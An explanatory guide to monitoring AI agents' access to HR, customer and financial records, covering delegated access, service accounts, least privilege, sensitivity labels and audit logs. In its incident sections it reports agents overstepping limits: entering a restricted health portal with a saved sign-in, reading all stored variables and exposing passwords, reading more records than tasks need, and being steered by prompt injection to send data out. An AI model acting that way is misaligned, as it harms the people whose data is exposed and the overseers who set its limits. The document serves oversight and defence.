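# Monitoring what AI agents read in HR, customer and financial records

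## How AI agents reach HR, customer and financial records

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that calls tools, such as a search or a database query, to carry out a task. Organisations now connect agents to the systems that hold their most sensitive records: personnel files, customer databases, ledgers and document stores. Monitoring an agent's access means recording which records it reads, comparing them with what its task needed, and stepping in when the two differ too much or when data leaves the organisation. Much of the method comes from employee monitoring. An awkward side effect is that a log of what an agent read also records what its user asked and whose records came up.

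Such connections are already an ordinary product feature. In May, Workday (2026), which makes HR and finance software, announced that employees and managers could ask its agent HR and finance questions inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. TechTarget's *Workday embeds Sana AI for HR inside Microsoft Copilot* lists vacation balances, pay statements and expense reports among the subjects the agent handles, and managers can also use it to approve timesheets.

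### One request, step by step

A manager with a team of twelve might ask an assistant of this kind, "How much leave does my team have left this year?"

The agent's software sends the language model the user's question as part of a longer prompt, which also contains standing instructions, a description of each tool the agent can call and usually a few facts about the user, such as an employee number.

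The model only generates text, so it reaches a database by writing a structured request for ordinary code to run. The request names a tool (here, something like "get leave balances") and gives the values to run it with (this manager's team, this year). Sometimes the tool is another agent. Microsoft says its Employee Self-Service agent passes questions about leave balances to a separate Workday agent, along with the context of the conversation.

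The request then goes to the connector, the software link through which an agent reads or writes in another system. The connector turns the request into a query that the HR system accepts and attaches an access token, a digital credential that lets software into a system without anyone entering a password each time. Microsoft's *Set up the simplified Workday integration for Employee Self-Service* gives an example of such a query, a template with blanks for the employee's number and the date, which the software fills in at run time. The HR system checks what the identity behind the token is allowed to see, then sends back records.

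The same guide shows a list of fields to extract from the response, such as job title. A connector built this way can discard the other fields before the model receives the data. A connector that doesn't filter fields passes on everything the HR system returned, which might include each person's sickness absences and home address as well as the leave balance. The data the model receives goes into its context, the text from which it generates its next output, and can stay there for the rest of the conversation.

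Finally, the model answers that the team has 143 days left. It may have repeated the loop several times first. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as taking in instructions and using them to fetch more context, repeatedly if needed. The agent may then act before it returns a response.

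The manager gets the same sentence whether the connector returned twelve numbers or twelve complete personnel files, so someone who reviews only the answers learns almost nothing about what the assistant read.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

How much the query can return depends largely on whose identity stands behind the token.

Under delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. According to Microsoft's documentation for agent developers, the user signs in, and the software exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. The agent can then reach only data that the user is allowed to see and has consented to let it access. A service account is an identity that belongs to software and has its own permissions, so no user needs to be present. What the agent can reach then depends entirely on the roles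 that an administrator gave the account.

In a company of 4,000 people, the model might handle the manager's earlier leave question with a sloppy query that asks for everyone's balance. Under delegated access, the HR system filters the result and returns only the twelve people the manager may see. Under a service account that can read the whole company, the same query returns all 4,000 records, and only the agent's own filtering can keep the manager from seeing the other 3,988.

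Microsoft's Workday connection has two versions. The older one, described in Microsoft's *Integrate Workday with your Employee Self-Service deployment*, uses the signed-in user's connection and two service accounts. Administrators put both accounts in security groups of the "Unconstrained" type. One account can read work email addresses, worker IDs and current staffing information, and the other can read job information and how compensation packages are set up. The newer version drops both accounts and uses the signed-in user's identity for every call to Workday. It is the default for new customers, but Microsoft still supports the older version, so anyone who takes over an existing deployment has to check which one it uses.

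Delegated access can still expose more data than a question requires. The newer version needs a connection whose scope covers at least payroll, staffing, organisational roles and leave, so an agent answering a question about leave uses a connection that can also carry payroll data. If the manager is allowed to see her team's salaries, the agent can retrieve them while answering a question that has nothing to do with pay. People also tend to collect permissions they never use, which mattered less when using them meant clicking through folders one at a time.

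A third arrangement, which is easy to overlook, is found in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The person who builds an agent can attach their own credentials to one of its tools, and everyone who uses the agent then queries with the builder's permissions. If a payroll analyst builds an agent that answers "when is payday?" and shares it with the office, she may also be sharing her own access to payroll records. Microsoft warns about this kind of oversharing, yet leaves the option on by default. Administrators can switch it off, but agents that run on a schedule then fail because no user is there to sign in.

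Correct permissions on each source also don't settle what an agent may combine from several. Booth and colleagues list as open questions how sensitive data is once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user is authorised to see the combination. For example, a manager may be allowed to see both a leave calendar and a list of benefit changes, but an agent that joins the two can reveal that an employee is pregnant.

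### Four failures and their causes

Organisations that monitor agents are looking for four different things.

- Excessive access is reading more records or fields than the agent's assigned task needs, whether or not its permissions allow it. Asked for leave balances, the agent retrieves whole personnel files.
- Internal exposure is showing a record to someone inside the organisation who should not see it. A team leader asks about the overtime budget and the answer includes a colleague's salary.
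- Over-exposure is passing data to a third party beyond what the user intended and the task required. Asked to send the pension provider the names of this month's new joiners, the agent attaches the full payroll sheet.
- Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation. The bank details of all staff go to an address that an outsider controls.

Excessive access often comes before over-exposure or exfiltration, but it can also happen on its own, with no visible consequence for anyone. Over-exposure and exfiltration both end with data outside the organisation. Exfiltration is a transfer that nobody authorised, whereas over-exposure is an authorised transfer that includes too much data, as happened with the pension provider.

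These names don't identify the cause of a failure, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a deleted database, which could result from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task.

An agent with loose permissions can reach records that should be closed to it. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health portals, which led to an official inquiry in September 2026. They rebuilt the incident offline and ran agents based on five current models through it. Although nobody told the agents to break in, they used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. They did so in none of the 30 control runs, which lacked only the hazard that the original report had blamed.

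An agent can also mishandle data it was right to read. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated small firm in which the agent, under no pressure, kept to approved sources in all ten runs. The paper also records some runs in which the agent put up to fifty client addresses into one visible field of a message, so every client could see who the others were. A check on what the agent had read would have found nothing wrong. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant on a routine code review could not find a configuration file, so it instead read all the variables stored on the machine and exposed live passwords and HR tokens.

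The two remaining causes involve attackers. They can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent treats text it reads as an instruction. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send data out without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstration rather than actual harm because no source documents an affected customer. Attackers can also steal the agent's credentials and query the HR system directly. The model then plays no part, although the log still shows the agent's identity. One cause can also enable another, because HR tokens like those in Udinmwen's case are the kind of credentials an attacker needs for such queries.

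### What monitoring of human insiders assumed

Companies have long watched for employees who misuse their legitimate access, and AI agents pose a similar risk. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, argues that traditional security controls fall short because agents can use legitimate credentials and improvise. But the usual warning signs of misuse rely on assumptions about people that agents violate to different degrees.

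Access outside working hours is worth investigating when a payroll clerk opens files at three in the morning, but not when a reconciliation agent is scheduled to run at that time every day. The time of access still has some value as a warning sign when an agent uses delegated access with a live sign-in, since the agent then works only when its user does.

Reading speed is a less useful warning sign. A person can open only so many records in an hour, so a monitoring team can set a threshold that bulk copying crosses but normal work rarely does. An agent can cross it while answering one legitimate question. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of incidents from the security company Cyera, mentions a data-enrichment process that got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million calls to other software over a single weekend. The accident led to a $47,000 bill. A threshold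 set for humans would catch it, along with a great deal of harmless agent activity. Raising thresholds more slowly does not help much either, because an agent that reads ten well-chosen salary records stays far below any of them.

Assuming that each account is used by one person probably causes the most trouble. If an agent reads HR files under a manager's delegated access and the HR system logs only the user, the manager appears to have read files she never saw. If an agent runs on its builder's credentials, every request reaches the connected system under the builder's account, no matter who asked the question. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for developing agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so a log entry under that identity cannot show which agent read the data. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for any agent that needs its own audit trail.

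A reviewer can usually compare what an agent read with its assigned task, because the task exists as text in the prompt or the agent's configuration. This makes agents easier to judge than employees in one respect, since employees rarely write down why they are opening a file.

### How often agents cause harm without an attacker

Nobody knows the rate. What exists is counts of incidents that became public, and these depend heavily on who did the counting.

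Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online threads about failures in production. They cleaned and sorted the reports using a series of prompts to the model Claude Opus 4.7, and researchers then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no external attacker.

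The figures are inconsistent. The three categories in the breakdown add up to 218, not 188, and data and secrets exposure accounts for 22 cases in one passage and 18 in another. Some of these cases have little to do with an agent's behaviour. In one, 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot were exposed through a publicly accessible database or interface, which is a storage mistake. Cyera sells data loss prevention software and a product called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial reason to find the problem large. The collection shows, at most, about twenty public cases of loosely defined exposure.

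Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, have no agent-security product to sell. They counted incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each report against the most detailed source they could open. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, but they publish enough detail for a reader to separate language-model agents from systems such as self-driving vehicles.

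| Collection | Cases without an attacker | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 of 344 verified cases | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 62 of 72 with real harm | None apparent |
| Kumar and colleagues | 34 of 81 with real harm, where a generative system acted | Yes |

The share of incidents without an attacker ranges from 42% to 86%. That spread reflects how incidents were selected more than how agents behave. Inclusion rules alone make a large difference. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) starts with 3,754 records from two public repositories and ends with 695 agent incidents under its own definition. Kumar and colleagues say their catalogue cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody counts the agents that ran without incident and organisations rarely report controls that worked. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that there is no structured form of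 reporting for agent incidents yet.

Still, all three collections contain a lot of harm that no attacker caused. The share is highest in the collection with no sales interest behind it, so marketing is unlikely to explain the finding.

Cyera's collection includes about twenty cases of exposed data and 65 of deleted data or code, but it probably understates the share of exposure cases. A company will notice when its production database disappears, but it may never learn that a salary reached the wrong manager, and if it does, it has little reason to announce it. Halamish and Tokarev also argue that exposure is under-reported, and their argument is good even though it serves their employer's interests.

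Excessive access on its own would rarely enter such a collection, because there is no injured party to report it. Evidence of it has to come from tests. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented tasks in fields including human resources, finance and customer support. No task involved an attacker, and each could be completed by reading only a minimum that the researchers had set in advance. Every agent exceeded that minimum in some cases, from 6.77% for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they needed.

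Zhang and colleagues built each case around a particular temptation, such as a request for all of a patient's fields when two would do, so those percentages don't estimate everyday behaviour. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and scored 20.56% and 48.22% respectively. The choice of model therefore matters, and an organisation would have to test its own agent on its own records to learn how it behaves.

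## Deciding what each agent may read

Zhang and colleagues could count how often agents read too much only because they had fixed in advance the minimum that each task required. An organisation likewise needs a written statement of an agent's task before it can call the agent's access excessive. A list of what the agent read isn't enough, because reading 300 people's bank details is normal for an agent that prepares the monthly payroll and alarming for one that answers questions about leave. Checking the agent's permissions isn't enough either, since they may allow more access than the task requires.

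### Writing down the task

"Supports HR with employee queries" is a poor statement because almost anything in a personnel file would fit it. A better one for a leave assistant might be: "Answers a signed-in employee's questions about their own annual leave this year. Reads the employee number, the yearly entitlement and the days taken. Shows the answer to that employee only." A reviewer can check any retrieval against this statement. If managers will also ask about their teams, the agent needs a second entry, since it will read other people's records.

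Data protection law also limits what an agent may read. In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* covers two relevant principles. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for using personal data and to stay within what people would reasonably expect. Data minimisation requires it to use only the personal data needed for that purpose. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. Data minimisation would then restrict very little, because nearly every field could count as necessary.

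According to the chapter, an organisation also needs "a justifiable reason" to give an agent access to information, and the chance that it might be useful one day is not enough. The two principles are already law, but Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a commentary from the law firm Covington, notes that the ICO did not intend the report itself as guidance or as formal regulatory expectations.

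Some agents have tasks that nobody can specify this tightly. A finance manager who asks why travel costs rose last quarter can't list the relevant files beforehand. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about such cases. Some wanted organisations to choose an agent's data up front and give it more once it had proved itself, while others preferred wide access from the start because context improves an agent's work. For HR and financial records, starting narrow is safer because people complain when a missing field leads to a bad answer, but nobody notices when an agent has access to a field it doesn't need. The statement for the finance agent can still set an outer boundary, such as the expense ledger and travel bookings but no payroll, and the manager's question then defines the narrower task. If the agent needs personal data beyond the boundary, it can ask a person for permission, which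 is one of the controls the ICO suggests.

### Finding the agents and naming their owners

An organisation can write these statements only for agents it knows about, and employees now build many of their own. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, describes a survey of over 1,100 full-time workers that Clutch, an online marketplace for business services, ran in September 2026. Of those workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those who tried had succeeded. Among the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data. The data included:

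- customer or client data (73%)
- internal documents (51%)
- employee or HR information (49%)
- financial records (33%)

If the 49% refers to all successful builders, it is roughly 330 people, or three in ten of everyone surveyed. That is probably too high for an ordinary workforce. The sample seems to lean towards keen users of AI, since nearly two-thirds had tried to build an agent. "Agent" may also include some very simple tools, since the most common use was writing, editing or summarising. Clutch also has a commercial interest, because its business depends on companies hiring outside help. The survey is better evidence that HR data reaches agents built outside the IT department than of how often this happens.

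Of these builders, 71% said their employers encouraged them. About three-quarters said they knew exactly what data their agents had access to, but some may be wrong. Clutch points out that an agent connected to several tools may reach more than its builder realises.

One unnoticed connection to an outside tool can give an attacker access to a company's internal systems. In April 2026, an attacker broke into Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker first compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google Workspace account. The attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted settings that customers had stored. Vercel initially identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a few more affected accounts, and closed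 the incident on 16 October.

Vercel's statement does not mention which permissions the employee had granted. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the employee signed up for its AI office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant these for the company's Google Workspace. Context.ai had lost the access tokens, so it had a reason to draw attention to Vercel's settings, but its version is consistent with the sequence of events Vercel describes.

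Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Someone who compiled an inventory from contracts and invoices would have missed the tool altogether.

An inventory of agents works better when it starts from the data. An agent that queries a system directly needs an identity and usually an access token, so the administrators of the HR system, the customer database, the ledger and the document store can each list which applications have access, what each may do and who approved it. Vercel recommended a small version of this when it published the identifier of the Context.ai application and urged Google Workspace administrators to check for it. The inventory should then add agents registered on agent-building platforms such as Copilot Studio. The last step is to ask employees, mainly about what each agent is for. They are also the best source on agents that have no token because someone feeds them exported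 spreadsheets by hand.

In organisations that use Microsoft's identity system, an administrator may not have approved every connection. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* explains that ordinary users can consent to some delegated permissions themselves. An administrator must approve more powerful delegated permissions and all permissions for software that runs with no user signed in.

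The ICO also points out that employees may create agents for one immediate task and soon delete them. A quarterly inventory would miss nearly all of these agents. The organisation can instead register whatever outlasts them, such as the connector, the service account or the template employees create them from, and apply one statement to every agent that uses it.

Each entry needs a named owner. Joint guidance on agentic AI from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies lists accountability gaps among the new risks. The owner should come from the department whose work the agent does. A payroll manager knows whether a reconciliation needs home addresses, but the administrator who installed the connector probably doesn't. The owner approves the task statement and any later request for more data. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over, the organisation should suspend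 the agent's access so that it doesn't keep reading salary data after everyone has forgotten why it needed to.

### Classifying the records

The next step is to decide how sensitive each field in each kind of record is. "HR data" is too broad a class, because it covers both job titles and sick notes. Three classes are enough to begin with: fields that any colleague may see, fields that people need a specific reason to see (salary, bank details, home address), and fields that the law protects more strictly. UK law calls the last group special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and trade union membership.

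A field can belong in a stricter class than its name suggests. The ICO warns that agents may infer special category data even when their purpose does not involve it. A "Days taken" field is fairly harmless if it holds only a total, but it can reveal an illness if it lists absence dates with a code for each. Whoever classifies the field has to look at its values and at what an agent could infer from them.

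Vercel's incident also shows the risk of leaving fields unclassified. Customers could mark a stored setting as "sensitive", which protected its value from being read later. The attacker decrypted settings that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive", but it told customers to treat any passwords, keys and database credentials among them as potentially exposed. An organisation avoids this mistake by treating every unclassified field as restricted until someone has looked at it.

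### Working out effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are what it can actually read once all the grants and limits have combined. Under delegated access, Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines them as an intersection:

effective permissions = what the user may read ∩ what the application may read

An agent acting for a user can access a record only if both the user's permissions and the administrator's grant allow it. An agent using a service account has no user behind it, so only the administrator's grant applies.

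Suppose an HR system holds 40 fields for each of 12,000 employees, or 480,000 values. An employee asks an agent how much leave she has left. To answer, the agent needs three fields from her record: her employee number, her entitlement and the days she has taken. The table shows how many values the agent could read under different arrangements, assuming employees may see their own whole record, managers may see the whole record of everyone in their team, and the HR director may see everything.

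| Identity behind the query | Application may read all 40 fields | Application may read 3 leave fields |
|---|---|---|
| Service account for the whole company | 480,000 | 36,000 |
| HR director, delegated access | 480,000 | 36,000 |
| Manager asking about a team of 12, delegated access | 480 | 36 |
| Employee, delegated access | 40 | 3 |

Filtering by record and filtering by field are both needed. Filtering by record removes far more values, since moving from the whole company to one employee divides the total by 12,000, while cutting 40 fields to three divides it by about 13. But the 37 fields that field filtering removes include salary, bank details and sickness absences. A leak of 36,000 leave figures would be embarrassing, but a leak of 12,000 bank account numbers could cost people money, even though it contains a third as many values.

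A service account with fixed permissions cannot implement the bottom row, because any of the 12,000 employees might ask the next question. The account would need access to all their records, and, as with the manager's team earlier, only the agent's own filtering would protect the records of everyone but the person asking.

The HR director's own permissions cover everything, though, so under delegated access only the application's permissions limit what her agent can read. Field filtering therefore matters most for senior staff and HR specialists.

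Service accounts suit work that runs with nobody signed in. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders every night needs only those two sets of records, and an account limited to them can read much less than the finance director's login can. The account's permissions also stay the same whoever starts the job, which makes them easier to review. A sensible default is to give agents that answer people's questions delegated access, and to give each agent that works unattended its own narrow service account.

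The best place to filter data is the HR system, because data it never releases can't be exposed later. If its permissions are too coarse, as with the Workday connection whose scope includes payroll, the connector has to discard the extra fields. In the leave example, the model would then get only three values, but the agent's effective permissions would still cover 40, and someone who stole the access token could read them all. A prompt instruction to read only leave data is useful but doesn't enforce a limit, because the model may misunderstand it or an attacker may use prompt injection to override it.

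Once the effective permissions are known, the owner can cut them to only what the task requires, a principle called least privilege. The easiest method is to start with the fields in the task statement, try the agent on a few dozen typical questions, and add a field only when an answer fails without it and the owner can write down why. For an agent already in use, the first permissions to remove are those that the audit log shows it has never used. Some of these cuts will be wrong, and a few people told the ICO that too little data would significantly limit what agents can do. An owner who can restore a field within a day will find it much easier to be strict.

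### Why search assistants find files that people did not

Access to document stores is harder to control than access to an HR database, because thousands of employees have set the permissions themselves, folder by folder. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only content they have permission to view. That protects a salary spreadsheet only if permission is limited to the people who should see it.

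Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists common causes of oversharing in SharePoint and OneDrive, its document storage systems. Someone sets a site to public, or leaves "everyone" as the default for sharing. A folder stops inheriting the restrictions of the folder above it. Someone shares a file with the ready-made group "everyone except external users", which is quicker than entering individual names but gives the entire company access.

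Suppose an HR officer gave all employees access to a bonus spreadsheet in 2021. For years, the file was protected only by being hard to find, since a colleague would have needed the link or a reason to search for the right words. Then the company introduces an assistant that searches everything an employee is allowed to open for relevant passages. When an employee asks "How are bonuses decided here?", the spreadsheet is the best match, and the answer she gets might include other people's bonuses. Nobody changed a permission or attacked anything, and delegated access worked as designed.

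Correcting the sharing is the real remedy, but it can take months in a large company. Microsoft offers two quicker measures for SharePoint. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a fixed list of people and overrides existing permissions. Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search but doesn't change its permissions, so everyone who could open the files still can.

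Hiding a site is less disruptive because nobody loses access to files they use, but it is also weaker. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that administrators can't apply the setting to OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and that it doesn't affect searches that start from within the site. Hiding too many sites also makes Copilot's answers less accurate, because it has less to draw on. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that files on hidden sites would no longer appear in Copilot even if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them, which implies that such files could appear until then.

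The fixed list is the better choice for a site with salary files, because the wrong people should not be able to open them at all. Hiding makes more sense as a temporary measure for a large, untidy archive while its owner reviews who it is shared with.

### How a sensitivity label can fail

Another option is to attach the limit to the document itself. A sensitivity label is a mark on a file or message, such as "Confidential", that software can use to restrict its handling. Data loss prevention (DLP) software recognises sensitive content and blocks or reports its movement. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label. One rule can cover many sites and mailboxes, and it blocks Copilot even when the person using it is allowed to open the file, which permissions can't do.

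These rules work only if a person or some software has already applied the label. They can also have gaps that aren't obvious from the rule's name. When Microsoft announced in 2025 that such rules would extend to email, they covered only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so Copilot could still read an older email about a redundancy plan even if it was correctly labelled. The preview version also produced no alerts or audit records.

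Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows a working rule. Its author sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule kept the email's text out of the reply, but the reply still revealed that the email existed.

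The author ran that test after Microsoft had repaired a fault tracked as CW1226324. A code error had let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the DLP rule. Customers first reported this on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February and, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. The alert, which described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. On 19 February the fix had still not reached all affected customers.

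Microsoft then told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is plausible on the known facts. The user had written the emails, they were in the user's own folders, and there is no sign that Copilot showed them to anyone else.

But administrators had set the rule to stop Copilot from processing the emails, not to control who could see them, and Copilot processed them anyway. If a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would handle its correspondence, this fault would have broken the promise even if only the lawyer who wrote the email read the summary. Copilot's access would have been excessive under the firm's own written limits.

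Microsoft also claimed in its reply that its data protection policies "remained intact". In its own advisory, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, it described Copilot as summarising emails "even though" they had a label and "a DLP policy is configured". The policies were intact only in the sense that the settings were still there. Microsoft did not respond when The Stack asked whether Copilot had sent any data out of customers' organisations or across boundaries inside them. Its later statement gave a general assurance about the internal boundaries, but customers could not check this without their own records of what Copilot had retrieved.

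The settings page would have shown a correct rule during those weeks, so the only reliable check is to ask the assistant for something the rule should block. Office365ITPros notes that Sent Items seems an easy place to test because confidential messages routinely end up there. An organisation can keep a harmless labelled message in each mail folder and a labelled file on each type of site, and ask the assistant about them every week and after every update. A weekly test that included Sent Items could have revealed this fault before Microsoft's alert did.

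## Recording what agents retrieve

While the fault in Copilot Chat lasted, customers needed an audit log to find out which labelled emails it had summarised. An audit log records who or what accessed which resource, and when. Microsoft 365 and most large business systems keep one, but what an entry contains varies a great deal between systems, and some retrievals aren't logged.

### What an entry needs to contain

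*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper about agents that work with little supervision, recommends linking each action to the request that started it, the permissions in force, the tool call, the data touched and the time. The table applies this to the manager's question about how much leave her team of twelve had left.

| Item | Example | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
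| Agent and version | Leave assistant, version 14 | Did the problem start with the latest update? |
| Person it acted for | The manager's user ID | Who may have seen the data? |
| Task or session | Session 88213, team leave balances | Did the task need this data? |
| Record and fields | 12 employee numbers; entitlement and days taken | Whose data was it, and did it include salaries? |
| Sensitivity label | "Restricted" | How closely did the organisation mean to guard this record? |
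| Action | Read | Did the agent also copy or change anything? |
| Result | Success, 12 records returned | Did the system release the data or refuse? |
| Destination of the output | The manager's chat window | Did the data go to anyone else? |

The log should store the label each record had when the agent read it. If the log looks up the current label instead, a harmless retrieval will look like a breach when an HR officer labels the file after an incident. The log should also store whether each request was granted or refused. If an agent requests 40 salary records and is refused every time, no data is exposed, but the reason for the requests may still need investigating.

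Adding more entries to a log can't make up for information that the entries leave out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks a rule against a log and allows three outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to tell. The outcome is always the third if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain. For example, if a log lists the employees whose records the leave assistant read but not the fields it read, even a million entries would not show whether it followed the rule "the leave assistant must not read salaries".

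Logs can easily fail to identify the person using an agent, because many users may share one service account. Suppose 300 employees use an HR agent that queries the personnel system through a single account. One of them learns a colleague's salary, and the colleague complains. The personnel system's log shows that the account read her salary at 14:02, but any of the 300 employees could have been using it. The agent's log might show who was using the agent at 14:02, but if six people were, matching the times only narrows the list to those six. The organisation then has to question all six, including five who did nothing, or tell the colleague that it doesn't know who saw her salary.

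To prevent this, the agent's software can send the user's ID and a session number with every query, and the personnel system can record both in the entry. Delegated access supplies the user's ID automatically but can leave out the agent's, and a useful entry includes both IDs.

Logs need even more detail when agents call other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a log format for these hand-overs that includes the calling agent, the agent it called, the task, the permissions used and the outcome. Each entry also has one number identifying the whole job and another identifying the step that triggered this one. If Microsoft's Employee Self-Service agent passes a manager's question about leave to a Workday agent, which then reads twelve records, an investigator can use those numbers to trace the reads back to the question. Without them, the log would show that the Workday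 agent read the records but not why.

### Microsoft's record of a Copilot interaction

Microsoft 365 stores Copilot's activity in Purview, its compliance product, in a type of record called CopilotInteraction. According to Microsoft, logging needs no extra setup in organisations that have auditing turned on. One record typically covers a prompt and the response or responses to it. The fields that matter most for monitoring access are:

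- **AccessedResources**, a list of the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer the prompt, each with an ID and usually a name and a web address.
- **SensitivityLabelId**, the code of the label on each item.
- **Action**, such as read, create or modify, and **Status**, which shows whether the action succeeded. If a policy blocked or restricted the access, a further field identifies the policy.
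- **AgentId**, **AgentName** and **AgentVersion**, for interactions that involved a particular agent.
- **Messages**, which holds an ID for the prompt and each response, and flags any attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions.

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023 in which an administrator used Copilot through Bing at 02:11 and Copilot read a labelled file called Document1.docx. Another field contains the value "BingWebSearch", which means Copilot also drew on the public web. A reviewer would want to know this about a session involving a confidential file.

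The same record doesn't show what the administrator asked or what Copilot answered, because Messages contains only two ID numbers. The label appears as a 36-character code that someone has to look up. The record gives the name and address of Document1.docx but none of its content. If the file had been a payroll spreadsheet with 4,000 rows, the record would look the same whether Copilot had used one row or all of them. It shows which application hosted the conversation but not what the user did with the answer.

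A second sample, from Copilot in Word, has an empty AccessedResources list. The document the user had open, AboutElephants.docx, appears in the Contexts field instead. A report that counts only AccessedResources would miss this document, even though Copilot in Word usually works on the open document. Microsoft's two pages also list different fields. The overview includes a conversation ID that the longer list lacks but omits AgentId and Status, so anyone building reports should start from a record exported from their own system.

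If the text of a conversation survives, it is stored separately from the audit entry. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the entry has only the transcript's ID, and a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. An administrator can also set the text's retention to zero days. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes records that show the user, time, application and files but no prompt. Either the text never reached Purview or the investigator lacks permission to read it. Bertram suggests sending a harmless made-up prompt and looking for it, which takes a few minutes and is better done before an incident.

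Purview's standard audit log keeps entries for 180 days. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) puts the limit at 365 days for organisations with an E5 licence. Under the shorter limit, if an agent shows an employee's file to someone in May, the log entry expires by the end of November, and an employee who learns of it in December can no longer find it in the log. An organisation that needs a longer history has to export the entries, though privacy law limits how long it may keep them.

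Microsoft's standard audit service includes agents built with its own Copilot Studio. For applications made by other companies, Microsoft collects no audit records until an administrator turns on a paid feature, and then charges by the number of records it takes in. Outside tools like the one the Vercel employee connected therefore get the least coverage by default, and an organisation can easily mistake an empty search result for evidence that nobody uses them.

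Security teams may instead be using Defender XDR, Microsoft's threat-detection product. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, lists the agents it covers, including those from Copilot Studio and Foundry and some that run on employees' computers. Microsoft 365 Copilot is not on the list. Its records are in Purview, and a team that wants to see them with the others has to import them into Sentinel, Microsoft's tool for collecting security logs. Some of the agent features also require an additional licence.

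### What other systems record

Salesforce, which makes customer databases, offers much finer detail. *ReportEventStream* describes the log entry created when someone runs or exports a report. The entry has fields for the user, the bot, the bot's session, the report's column headings and the number of rows returned. If an agent was asked for a phone number but pulled 60,000 rows with a column for account balances, a reviewer could see that in the entry. However, nearly all the fields can be empty, including the bot's ID. The log also requires a paid add-on and covers only reports, so another log is needed to record an agent opening customers' records one at a time.

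A Salesforce log entry can even include the report's data. Reviewers can then answer almost any question about what the agent saw, but the log becomes a second copy of the customer database, readable by everyone who can search it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is itself a valuable target because it contains tasks, personal data and details of access tokens.

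*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash in place of the retrieved content. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and the same data always gives the same code. If a leaked file turns up, an investigator can calculate its hash and check whether the agent retrieved that exact version. This works well for documents but badly for short fields such as salaries. Someone who has the hash of a salary can find the salary by hashing every whole number from 20,000 to 200,000, which takes well under a second. For short fields, the organisation should mix a secret key into the calculation or record only the field's name.

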